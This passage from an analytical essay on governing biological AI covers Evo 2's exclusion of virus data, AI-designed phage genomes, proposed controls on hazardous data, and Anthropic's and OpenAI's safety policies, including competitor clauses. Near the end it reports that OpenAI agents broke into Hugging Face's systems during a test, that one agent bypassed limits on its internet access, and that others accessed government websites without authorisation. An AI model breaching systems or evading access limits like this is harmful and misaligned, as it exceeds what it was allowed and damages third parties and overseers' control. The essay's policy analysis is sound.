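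Published tests would make restrictions easier to trust, because other scientists could judge whether a restriction matched the danger. There is little evidence that signatories run such tests. Curtis and colleagues say that many in their community helped to write the pledge or signed it. Their survey asked how respondents had evaluated biosecurity in their own work. Some described checking individual proteins, for instance for toxicity, but nobody described assessing a model. Many respondents may not develop models, so this doesn't show that signatories broke their promises.

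The submission does list four cases in which developers assessed or reduced a model's risks: AlphaFold 3, ESM3, the genome model Evo and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's viral genome model, Protein Set Transformer. The developers used different methods, but all apparently began evaluating after the main training, when most of the money had been spent. Curtis and colleagues knew of no developer who had decided in advance what result would require a safeguard. Without such a threshold, a developer can keep a promise to test a model and still release it whatever the result.

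Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, two of whom had signed the pledge as supporters, argue in *AI and biosecurity* (Science, August 2024) that voluntary assessment will not be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, many model developers know little about biosecurity, and there are no agreed standard tests. The article calls on governments to require tests only for models trained with very large amounts of computing power and biological data, and for those trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that is not widely available.

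Curtis and colleagues object to using computing power as a measure of danger. GEMME, one of the most effective models for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, takes minutes to train on an ordinary laptop. The rule about sensitive data partly addresses this objection, but it would not cover a small, capable model trained only on public data.

The Wisconsin case shows that a university group can assess a model that looks risky without keeping it secret. Before releasing Protein Set Transformer, its developers calculated what share of the viruses in their training data infect humans and other mammals, counted the sequences that appear on official watchlists, and asked independent experts to consider the likely effects. They then published the code and weights. One of the developers, Anthony Gitter, also co-wrote the letter to Nature.

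## Evo 2: an open genome model with virus data left out

The developers of Evo 2 also gave their model away, but they first excluded the training data that worried them most, which came from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, animals and plants. Evo 2 is a genome language model, which learns from DNA much as a chatbot's model learns from text. The Arc Institute built it with the chip company NVIDIA and scientists at Stanford and two University of California campuses. The team released the model's weights, code and training data.

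Leaving out the virus data let the team keep almost everything that academics compete for, including a record-sized model, a paper in Nature and thousands of users. The omission mainly hurt people who study the excluded viruses. Releasing the weights greatly weakened the safeguard, because anyone could now retrain the model.

### What Evo 2 does

Evo 2 learns by predicting the next nucleotide, or letter, in a DNA sequence and adjusting itself when the prediction is wrong. Nucleotides are the building blocks of DNA and RNA. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the training data contained over 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes and other sources. Training took several months on more than 2,000 NVIDIA chips. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

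A model that can estimate how likely a sequence is can also score mutations, because a change that makes a gene's sequence much less likely is probably harmful. Arc says that Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at telling harmless from potentially harmful variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The model can also write new sequences, one letter at a time.

The team announced a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) for 19 February 2025 and released the model with it. Nature published the paper in early March 2026, as AZoLifeSciences' *Evo 2 AI Model Learns Patterns Across DNA of Life* (2026) reported. By then outside groups had used the model, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes some of their work. One group used it to study genetic risk in Alzheimer's patients. Another compressed it into a smaller model for studying how DNA folds, which would have been hard to do without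 the weights. The compression cut the time and memory needed by a factor of 500.

### Leaving out the viruses

A model trained without certain sequences learns little about what they should look like, so it should do badly at tasks involving them however someone phrases the request. A chatbot's filter, by contrast, has to detect a dangerous request before it can block it.

Evo 2's developers excluded the viruses of all eukaryotes from its training data, including many that are harmless to people, but kept more than 2 million genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Excluding such a broad category spares developers from having to decide which viruses are dangerous. It also makes it harder for a model to learn about a dangerous virus from its harmless relatives.

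Arc reports that the exclusion worked on the model as released. Evo 2 became worse at predicting the sequences of human viruses and at related tasks, and when testers tried to make it write proteins from disease-causing viruses, the output was "effectively random". The developers ran these tests themselves. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar drop in ESM3's scores on virus tasks after its developers filtered the training data, so the effect appears in both DNA and protein models.

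The effect may not last, since later studies found that further training could restore some of the excluded capability. Even so, the exclusion makes misuse harder. Someone who wants the missing capability now needs suitable data, computing power and the skill to retrain a large model. If the model had been trained on everything, they might have needed only to download it. These requirements may deter an amateur but would do little to stop a state weapons programme.

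Leaving out the virus data also hinders defensive research. Vaccine developers want to know which mutations might let a virus escape immunity, and Evo 2 predicts this poorly for human viruses. It is probably also less useful for gene therapy, which often uses modified viruses to carry genes into human cells. Nobody seems to have measured how much research this has delayed. The loss may be modest, because virologists already have specialised tools such as GEMME, the model that trains in minutes on a laptop. But attackers can use specialised tools too, so the exclusion gives less protection the more easily such tools can replace Evo 2.

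Some people who might be expected to notice the drawbacks of leaving out virus data support doing so. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*, engineers who work in vaccine manufacturing and public health security describe data exclusion as one useful safeguard and say such measures need to be tested and strengthened.

### Sixteen working viruses

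When Evo 2 came out, nobody knew whether it could write a working genome. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, an article from April 2025, noted that no laboratory had built a genome written by Evo 2 and tested it in living cells. That September, a team at Stanford and Arc reported doing so in a preprint. The team was led by Brian Hie, one of Evo 2's senior developers.

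In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1, to write genomes modelled on ΦX174, a well-studied phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Its genome is tiny, with 11 genes and about 5,400 nucleotides. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version of the paper on 6 August 2026.

The team generated thousands of candidate genomes, screened them by computer and chose nearly 300 to make. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the laboratory built 285 of them, and 16 produced viruses that reproduced and killed bacteria. That success rate of about one in 18 is more impressive than it sounds, because a single wrong letter can make a genome useless.

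Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature spark medical hope* reports that the 16 phages each carried 67 to 392 new mutations compared with the closest natural strain. One shares about 93% of its sequence with known phages, and some guidelines count anything below 95% as a new species.

The most useful result for medicine was that the designed phages could help overcome bacterial resistance. Doctors in some countries treat stubborn infections with phages, but bacteria can evolve to resist them. King and colleagues grew two strains of *E. coli* that ΦX174 could no longer infect. A mixture of the designed phages soon overcame both, while a mixture of similar natural phages overcame neither. The successful phages had exchanged stretches of DNA and picked up new mutations in the culture, so they differed somewhat from the models' designs. The designs probably helped by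 providing more variety for evolution to act on. The experiments used a harmless laboratory strain, and treating patients is much harder.

Critics dispute how much the AI contributed. A review of the preprint on PREreview praised the laboratory work but said that, without comparisons against explicit baselines, it was hard to tell whether the model had made a real advance. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, compares the exercise to training a chatbot on thousands of poems, including many copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking it for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross. The comparison is fair in that the team steered the models closely towards one phage. But a genome with a few hundred random changes would probably not produce a working phage, whereas a poem with that many wrong letters would still be readable.

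In the post, eukaryote doubts that the phages are really new but still writes of the research, "It's cool that you can do this! Please stop."

### The precautions in the phage study

King and colleagues chose a virus that can't infect people and a strain of bacteria that doesn't cause disease. They worked at the biosafety level suited to both, with some extra precautions, and found that the new phages infected only the intended host. They also relied on the Evo models having been trained without data from eukaryotic viruses. They advise other groups that design whole genomes to consult safety and security professionals throughout.

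ΦX174 was also useful for the research. Hie told Science News, in *AI generated its first working genome*, that because researchers know this phage so well, his team would be able to see how novel the AI's mutations were. Since the safe choice was also convenient, we can infer little from it about what the team would do if safety and convenience conflicted.

Most of these precautions were voluntary. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* quotes Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, as saying "we're running on a lot of goodwill".

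In a commentary published with the paper, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University said that nobody should extend the work to viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. Vesti.bg's *Пробив или тревога*, a Bulgarian summary of The Guardian's coverage, reports that they don't know whether the method would work on such viruses. It also quotes Tom Ellis, who engineers synthetic genomes at Imperial College London, as saying that this was the smallest and easiest genome to make. This is a reason to doubt that dangerous viruses will soon follow, but researchers still have to decide how cautious to be in the meantime.

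### What scientists gain by publishing first

Scientists get most of the credit for a discovery by reporting it first, and a team that comes second may have to publish in a less prestigious journal. King and colleagues claim a first in their abstract, introduction and discussion. The title of their preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, also included the word "novel", but the version in Science dropped it.

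A team that delays publication out of caution risks losing credit for being first. As an invented example, suppose a rival has a 5% chance each month of publishing the same result. A team that waits three months for a safety review then has a 1 − 0.95^3 = 14% chance of the rival publishing first. If it keeps its work private through eleven months of peer review, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^11 = 43%.

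Preprints protect scientists from most of this risk by immediately putting a date on their claim, but they also leave journals with little power over hazardous work. When Nature published the Evo 2 paper, the weights had been public for about a year. According to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages*, the versions of Evo adapted for the phage study were free to download when the preprint came out. Science published the paper nearly eleven months later. A reviewer at either journal who had wanted the models withheld would have been too late.

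Citations reward scientists for making things that others can use. A year after Evo 2's release, Arc reported that the preprint had over 200 citations, the models had more than 100,000 downloads from one popular site, and the training data had more than 48,000 downloads. It also noted that Evo 2 had been the largest fully open biological model when it appeared. Arc evidently values these figures, since it advertises them, and it could not have had most of them without giving the model away.

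Funders and sponsors can push for wider release or for more caution. NVIDIA contributed researchers, engineers and its computing platform to Evo 2. It also sells chips for running such models, so it benefits when the models spread. Its director of digital biology, Anthony Costa, praised Arc for "releasing these capabilities broadly". Public funders could require more caution from grantees, but those requirements don't bind anyone who works without their money.

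The Evo team has said that it excluded the viruses for safety and shared the model so that other scientists could build on it. It has not said that it released the weights to win citations or posted the phage preprint early to beat a rival. Those motives are only inferred from what academics generally gain by such choices.

The team's choice of safeguard gives the inference some support. Leaving out data needn't delay a paper, and it did not affect most of the results that made Evo 2 famous. Withholding the weights would have hurt the team much more, as the protest over AlphaFold 3's code suggests. One would expect careful people who also wanted credit to leave out the data but release the weights. But people who sincerely believed that open models do more good than harm would have done the same. Prestige may have influenced which precaution the team chose, but there is little sign that it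 stopped them from being cautious at all.

### Whether voluntary caution is enough

In their 2024 article, Bloomfield and colleagues cited the pressure to publish as a reason not to rely on voluntary assessment, but offered no data on how strong that pressure is. They argued mainly by analogy with experiments on people and work with live Ebola virus, where society doesn't rely on scientists' promises alone. Three of the group had also helped write the first Evo paper.

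Evo 2 fits their argument only in part. Its developers faced the usual pressure to publish, but still took a precaution that nobody demanded. They also had advice on responsible development from Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and her laboratory, who worked with them. But there were no agreed standard tests, so the team designed its own and decided for itself that the results were good enough.

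Most groups that build biological models are smaller and have no such advisers. Evo 2 therefore shows that academic groups can choose to be cautious, but not that most will. As in the unilateralist's curse, one careless laboratory can undo much of what the others achieve. Very few biological models have safeguards, which suggests that Bloomfield and colleagues were right to worry, even though many of the models don't need them.

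The mandatory tests they proposed, though, would probably not have applied to Evo 2. They suggested 10^26 operations as a possible threshold for computing power. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each nucleotide the model reads. For Evo 2 that gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is about 2% of the threshold. Their rule on sensitive data probably would not have covered Evo 2 either, because its developers had left out the worrying viruses.

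### The proposal to control hazardous data

By 2026 several of the same people were arguing for controls on the data itself. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, sets out the idea, and the workshop paper *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* describes how it might work. Hernandez-Boussard and Jassi Pannu helped to write both of these papers and the Evo 2 paper.

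The idea grew out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, as two of its authors explain in a Lawfare interview (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*). More than 100 researchers endorsed a general call from that meeting to prevent harmful uses of biological AI, though their endorsement did not cover this particular scheme.

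The case for controlling data is that producing it is harder than copying a model. Measuring how changes to a virus alter its behaviour takes a laboratory, money and trained people. A rule for the few groups that produce such data would therefore affect far fewer people than a rule for everyone who uses AI in biology.

The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it:

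| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave, including whether they can jump between species | Users prove who they are |
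| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | What could make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance, and the strictest security |

The virus genomes that Evo 2's developers left out belong in level 1, the mildest of the restricted levels. The main concern at the higher levels is experimental results that link a virus's genes to its behaviour.

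Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. The authors don't want the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write them, because a body that funds research may not be objective about its risks. They would accept NIH rules as a stopgap if Congress did nothing. Unlike most existing American rules on hazardous research, the Board's rules would also cover companies and privately funded laboratories.

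Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would review the most worrying experiments. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body.

For the most sensitive data, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and get back only results that had passed a check. Researchers in England already study health records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. Such systems are still unproven for training large AI models. A model trained on highly hazardous data would also have to stay in the secure environment, since the proposal bars exporting its weights.

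Under that last rule, a group that trained a model on level 4 data could publish its findings but could not release the model openly and collect the citations, so it would lose some of the prestige that Evo 2's developers were able to keep. Its competitors would face the same limit, so a careful group would have less reason to fear losing out to a careless one. The deadlines would also reduce that fear. In the invented race above, a group would run a 2.5% risk of losing priority during a two-week wait for a decision, compared with 14% during a three-month review.

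### Objections to the data controls

Much of the data is already public, and the proposal applies only to new data. It would not remove the virus genomes that anyone can download now, so it would do little to make Evo 2's exclusion harder to undo. Its supporters reply that the data they most want to protect is rare. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models (2026)*, a summary of part of the US National Academies' report, says well-curated biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. If so, most of the dangerous data does not exist yet, and governments still have time to control it.

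This reply assumes that a model needs the rare experimental data to become dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict how well viruses will fare from genetic sequences alone. They say they would have to revise their levels if sequences turned out to be enough. Allison Berke of RAND, who helped write the workshop paper, told Scientific American that researchers don't know how training data translates into capability. The scheme depends on this question, and experiments that leave out different kinds of harmless data and measure the effect could help answer it.

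The controls could also slow urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response? (2026)*, a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies the scheme to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it enters cells, and companies were designing vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The post argues that much of this work could have fallen into level 3 or 4.

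The proposal allows the restrictions to be lifted during an outbreak. But someone has to decide that an outbreak is serious enough, and in January 2020 nobody knew how serious Covid-19 would be. The post, which otherwise praises the proposal, asks for an exception that takes effect quickly, without long deliberation. An automatic trigger would meet this objection. For example, accredited laboratories could get access to the data on a virus as soon as it began to spread between people. This would sometimes release hazardous data for an outbreak that soon ended, but that seems a smaller risk than delaying a vaccine.

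Delays in ordinary times are a more predictable problem. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists complain that some of their decisions look arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues cite these problems in arguing for deadlines and appeals, which would help only if the committees had enough staff to meet the deadlines.

Secure computers powerful enough to train AI are too expensive for a small university to build, so poorer laboratories could be shut out. Under the proposal, Congress would pay for a shared platform, which could then charge users for its running costs. That might work for small American laboratories, but it offers less to scientists in poor countries. They may have trouble paying the fees or getting accredited, and their requests might draw extra suspicion because the suggested security measures include flagging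 access from unexpected countries. They may also be the people who collected the virus samples. Free accreditation and reserved computing time for laboratories abroad would make the scheme fairer and might make foreign governments more willing to join.

Those governments would have to join eventually, because restricting data in one country offers little protection if another publishes the equivalent. The authors accept that the scheme can only work in the long run if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. A fairly small number of countries may matter most. Bloomfield and colleagues looked at 59 publications on biological models in 2024 and found that 83% had authors in the United States, Britain, China or Germany. But that count covered the people who build models, and the scheme would need the agreement of the countries that produce the data.

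In the United States, lawmakers do not seem to be in a hurry. Tessa Alexanian, who works on biosecurity standards at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, told Scientific American that policymakers worry that too much regulation would block useful research. Berke thinks lawmakers are waiting for a "shocking demonstration" of what biological AI can do before they act.

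## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

The companies that build frontier language models mostly set their own rules on biological risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a policy that calls for stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous abilities, and each has reserved some freedom to change its approach if rivals are less careful. Neither appears to have used that freedom to weaken a biological safeguard, but Anthropic has cited rivals' behaviour as a reason for promising less.

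### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for extra safeguards. The developer tests its models for that ability and must add the safeguards if a model has it.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the threshold for biology also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic promised to repeat its thorough tests after a large enough jump in capability, or after six months of smaller improvements.

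Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Half of ASL-3 deals with misuse by customers, and its defences must withstand persistent attempts to get round them. The other half protects the model's weights from theft by anyone other than states. Anthropic expected this protection to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

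If these safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model from use or, if it couldn't secure the weights, delete them. It also promised to pause training any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security measures were in place.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which has two levels, High and Critical, for each type of risk. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help novices to create known threats. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. The difference matters a great deal because so few novices completed the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

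### Two decisions made without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI both first applied their biological safeguards in 2025, as a precaution. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them, though it had not established that it had. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having High capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

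Three months earlier, OpenAI had written in its *Preparedness Framework* that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology, even without safeguards. If either company had waited for proof of danger, it could have kept selling its new model without the extra safeguards, perhaps for years.

When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its policy, it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials could provide more evidence, but they take so long that better models come out before the trials finish.

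Anthropic reports that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place unilaterally and "at reasonable costs". It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own first policy in 2023, and that some companies later added similar filters for questions about bioweapons. Anthropic is assessing its own influence, but the timing is consistent with its account. Competition between these companies has therefore not always pushed safety standards down.

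### Anthropic's current thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2). CB-1 is close to the old threshold. It concerns people who have basic technical training, and chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

CB-2 is a threshold for new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of Covid-19. A model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic pictures the team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from the best universities, and the rare experts as numbering perhaps a few hundred worldwide.

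For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it will do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. At CB-1, the two lists are nearly the same. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its recommendation for the industry, whatever other companies do.

At CB-2, the higher threshold, Anthropic promises less than it recommends for the industry. It commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and to telling policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends that the industry make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to get round a model's safeguards or steal its weights, which would probably require security close to the second-highest level on a scale devised by RAND. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its caution about biology therefore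 depends on rivals mainly at CB-2, where a mistake could do the most damage.

### What the competitor clauses allow

A competitor clause in a safety policy lets a company relax a safeguard if rivals do not apply a comparable one. Anthropic's 2025 policy had one in a footnote. OpenAI announced its own in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism. Anthropic's 2026 policy replaces the footnote with an appendix of commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations.

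| Policy | Situation | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" | It "may adjust our requirements", after confirming that the risk has changed, saying so publicly and checking that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Its safeguards must stay "more protective" |
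| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic clearly leads in highly capable models | It must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All rivals with highly capable models have strong safeguards | It must match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | It must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

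OpenAI's wording may change soon. The company was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In a 2025 footnote, Anthropic promised to hold back unless a rival behaved badly. In a 2026 appendix, it reversed that default and promised to delay only if its rivals are well behind or equally careful. It has made no promise to delay if some rivals are close and careless, which is the case people worry about most.

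The new promises to delay also have little to do with biology. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. A model could cross CB-2 without meeting that definition, and the appendix would then not oblige the company to delay it, even if Anthropic were far ahead. After readers raised questions, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which is useful but isn't a commitment outsiders can hold it to.

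### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic made this change on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. It argued mainly that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. In its view, if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

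Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards, citing RAND's judgement that its highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the policy's higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

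Another justification was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a higher danger threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that admitting this could have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a fair criticism of any policy in which the developer evaluates its own models. Anthropic still applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 when in doubt, but ASL-3 was affordable. The incentive would be stronger at a threshold that could halt the company's work.

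Critics replied that making an unconditional promise conditional was a drastic change, and that Anthropic should have written a conditional promise from the start if it meant one. Defenders pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that rivals' behaviour might lead it to do so.

Both sides can quote the 2025 text. In the body of the policy, Anthropic said it "will pause training" if the necessary security was missing. The exception for careless rivals was in footnote 17, attached to a sentence about how the company approves changes, so a reader could easily have thought the promise was firm. The footnote applied only if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that this had happened, but said the situation it feared looked likely enough to prepare for.

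Critics can also cite Anthropic's own account of the old policy, in which the company credits the fixed requirements with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous biological questions. Under version 3.0, many of its planned improvements are public goals on which it grades itself, and a company under commercial pressure can miss a goal more easily than it can break a promise.

### Whether the exceptions are reasonable

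The case for competitor clauses is that keeping a safeguard prevents little harm if a rival offers the same help without one. A clause can also discourage rivals from dropping their safeguards. In the two-firm example, restraint could last if each firm expected the other to retaliate, and publishing a clause warns the other firm in advance.

A safety policy that depends on what rivals do only works if companies can see what the others are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of the competitive situations in its policy applies. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI similarly complains of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company that has to guess how careful its rivals are, and stands to gain from assuming they are careless, will sometimes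 be wrong.

One company's use of its exception can then trigger another's. Suppose five companies sell similar models, and each has a 10% chance each year of dropping its biological safeguards for reasons of its own. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If the companies ignore each other, an average of 0.5 companies drop their safeguards each year. If the rest follow as soon as one does, the average rises to 0.41 × 5, or about two.

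The danger added when companies follow a rival in dropping safeguards again depends on how replaceable their models are. If one unprotected model is as good as another, an attacker finds what they need in 41% of years whether or not other companies follow the first, so those that follow add no danger. But if the first company has a weak model, the attacker gains a great deal when the leading companies follow. The second case seems more realistic because frontier language models differ in ability.

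OpenAI's conditions would slow such a slide, since it has promised to stay more protective than the rival that prompted the change, but they might not stop it. If two companies repeatedly relaxed their safeguards to slightly above each other's level, the overall risk could build up without either company raising it much in any one step.

The argument about losing influence is also much stronger as a reason not to pause development than as a reason to relax a biological filter. A company that stops training new models may fall behind within months and then have less say over how the industry behaves. A company that keeps its filter for dangerous virology still has a leading model and loses only some customers in biology. Anthropic seems to accept this distinction, since it made its promises to delay depend on rivals but not its CB-1 protections. OpenAI's clause makes no exception for biology,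 although OpenAI is not obliged to use it there.

### How outsiders could tell that a company had used a clause

OpenAI has promised to announce any such change. Anthropic would have to explain itself in a Risk Report, which it now publishes every three to six months. If it judged that AI was imposing a high risk on the world and went ahead partly because other companies' systems posed similar dangers, it would have to compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it had done to promote regulation. If the similar dangers posed by other companies were a major part of its reasoning, the report would need approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on policy.

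These rules would leave a useful record, though Anthropic can redact parts of it. The company has to bring in external reviewers only if the Trust asks for a review, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that meets the company's definition of highly capable. A decision about biology alone might therefore get no independent check.

If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards without announcing it, the evidence would be indirect. Suppose a rival released a capable model without biological safeguards, and a few weeks later OpenAI's models began to answer virology questions they used to refuse. OpenAI might have relaxed its standards, or it might have improved its filter to block fewer harmless questions. Outside testers could distinguish the two by checking whether the new filter was as good as the old one at stopping dangerous requests. Internal documents that mentioned the rival would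 be stronger evidence, but they would probably surface only through a lawsuit, an official investigation or a leak.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have invoked such a clause for biology. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic still wrote that the situation in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards "has not yet arisen". OpenAI does not seem to have announced any change to its biological safeguards in response to a rival. A company that wanted an excuse to relax its safeguards might already have one, because those on open-weight language models are so easy to remove.

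A company can also rewrite its policy, which is simpler than invoking a clause. Anthropic did this openly in February and gave its reasons. Laws in California and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and OpenAI has written a separate document to show how it complies. These requirements make rewrites easier to spot but do not by themselves prevent them.

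### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down anyway. OpenAI did so for cybersecurity reasons. During a test in July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI then paused some work with models that could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it also paused internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, until that work met stricter security rules.

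OpenAI made its decision about Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and the Astra tests as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards.

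In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that the pause followed a series of security failures. In one, an agent bypassed limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites.

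Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. It said it made this decision independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

These decisions weaken the claim that competition prevents companies from pausing alone. OpenAI says it stopped without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Stopping may have been a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because OpenAI was short of computing power at the time. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones.

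Companies may not respond the same way to a biological danger. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim is identifiable and investigators can often trace the attack to the developer. The developer then faces angry customers, lawsuits and official inquiries, so it bears a large share of the harm itself. An outbreak would be much harder to trace to a chatbot, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The first serious incident might also be a pandemic, in which case precautions adopted in response would come too late to prevent it.

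The Astra tests are a more hopeful precedent, because OpenAI acted on them before the model had done any damage. The biological safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent came about in the same way. But cyber skills are easier to test than biological ones, because a developer can let the model attack a practice network and learn within days whether it got in. No developer can safely run the equivalent test with a dangerous virus, so a decision to pause because of biological risks would probably rest on weaker evidence than OpenAI had about Astra.

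Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. In its November statement, OpenAI called for shared standards so that more cautious developers would not be at a competitive disadvantage. It suggested basing the standards mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

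Common standards would remove much of the reason for competitor clauses. But perplexity is a poor basis for them in biology, because a model's general skill at predicting text doesn't show how much it knows about viruses or whether its filters work. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and that outsiders can't verify those OpenAI has published. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits. A shared standard for biology would need its own tests, and companies would have to agree in advance how to handle ambiguous results.

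## Restricting biology in commercial chatbots

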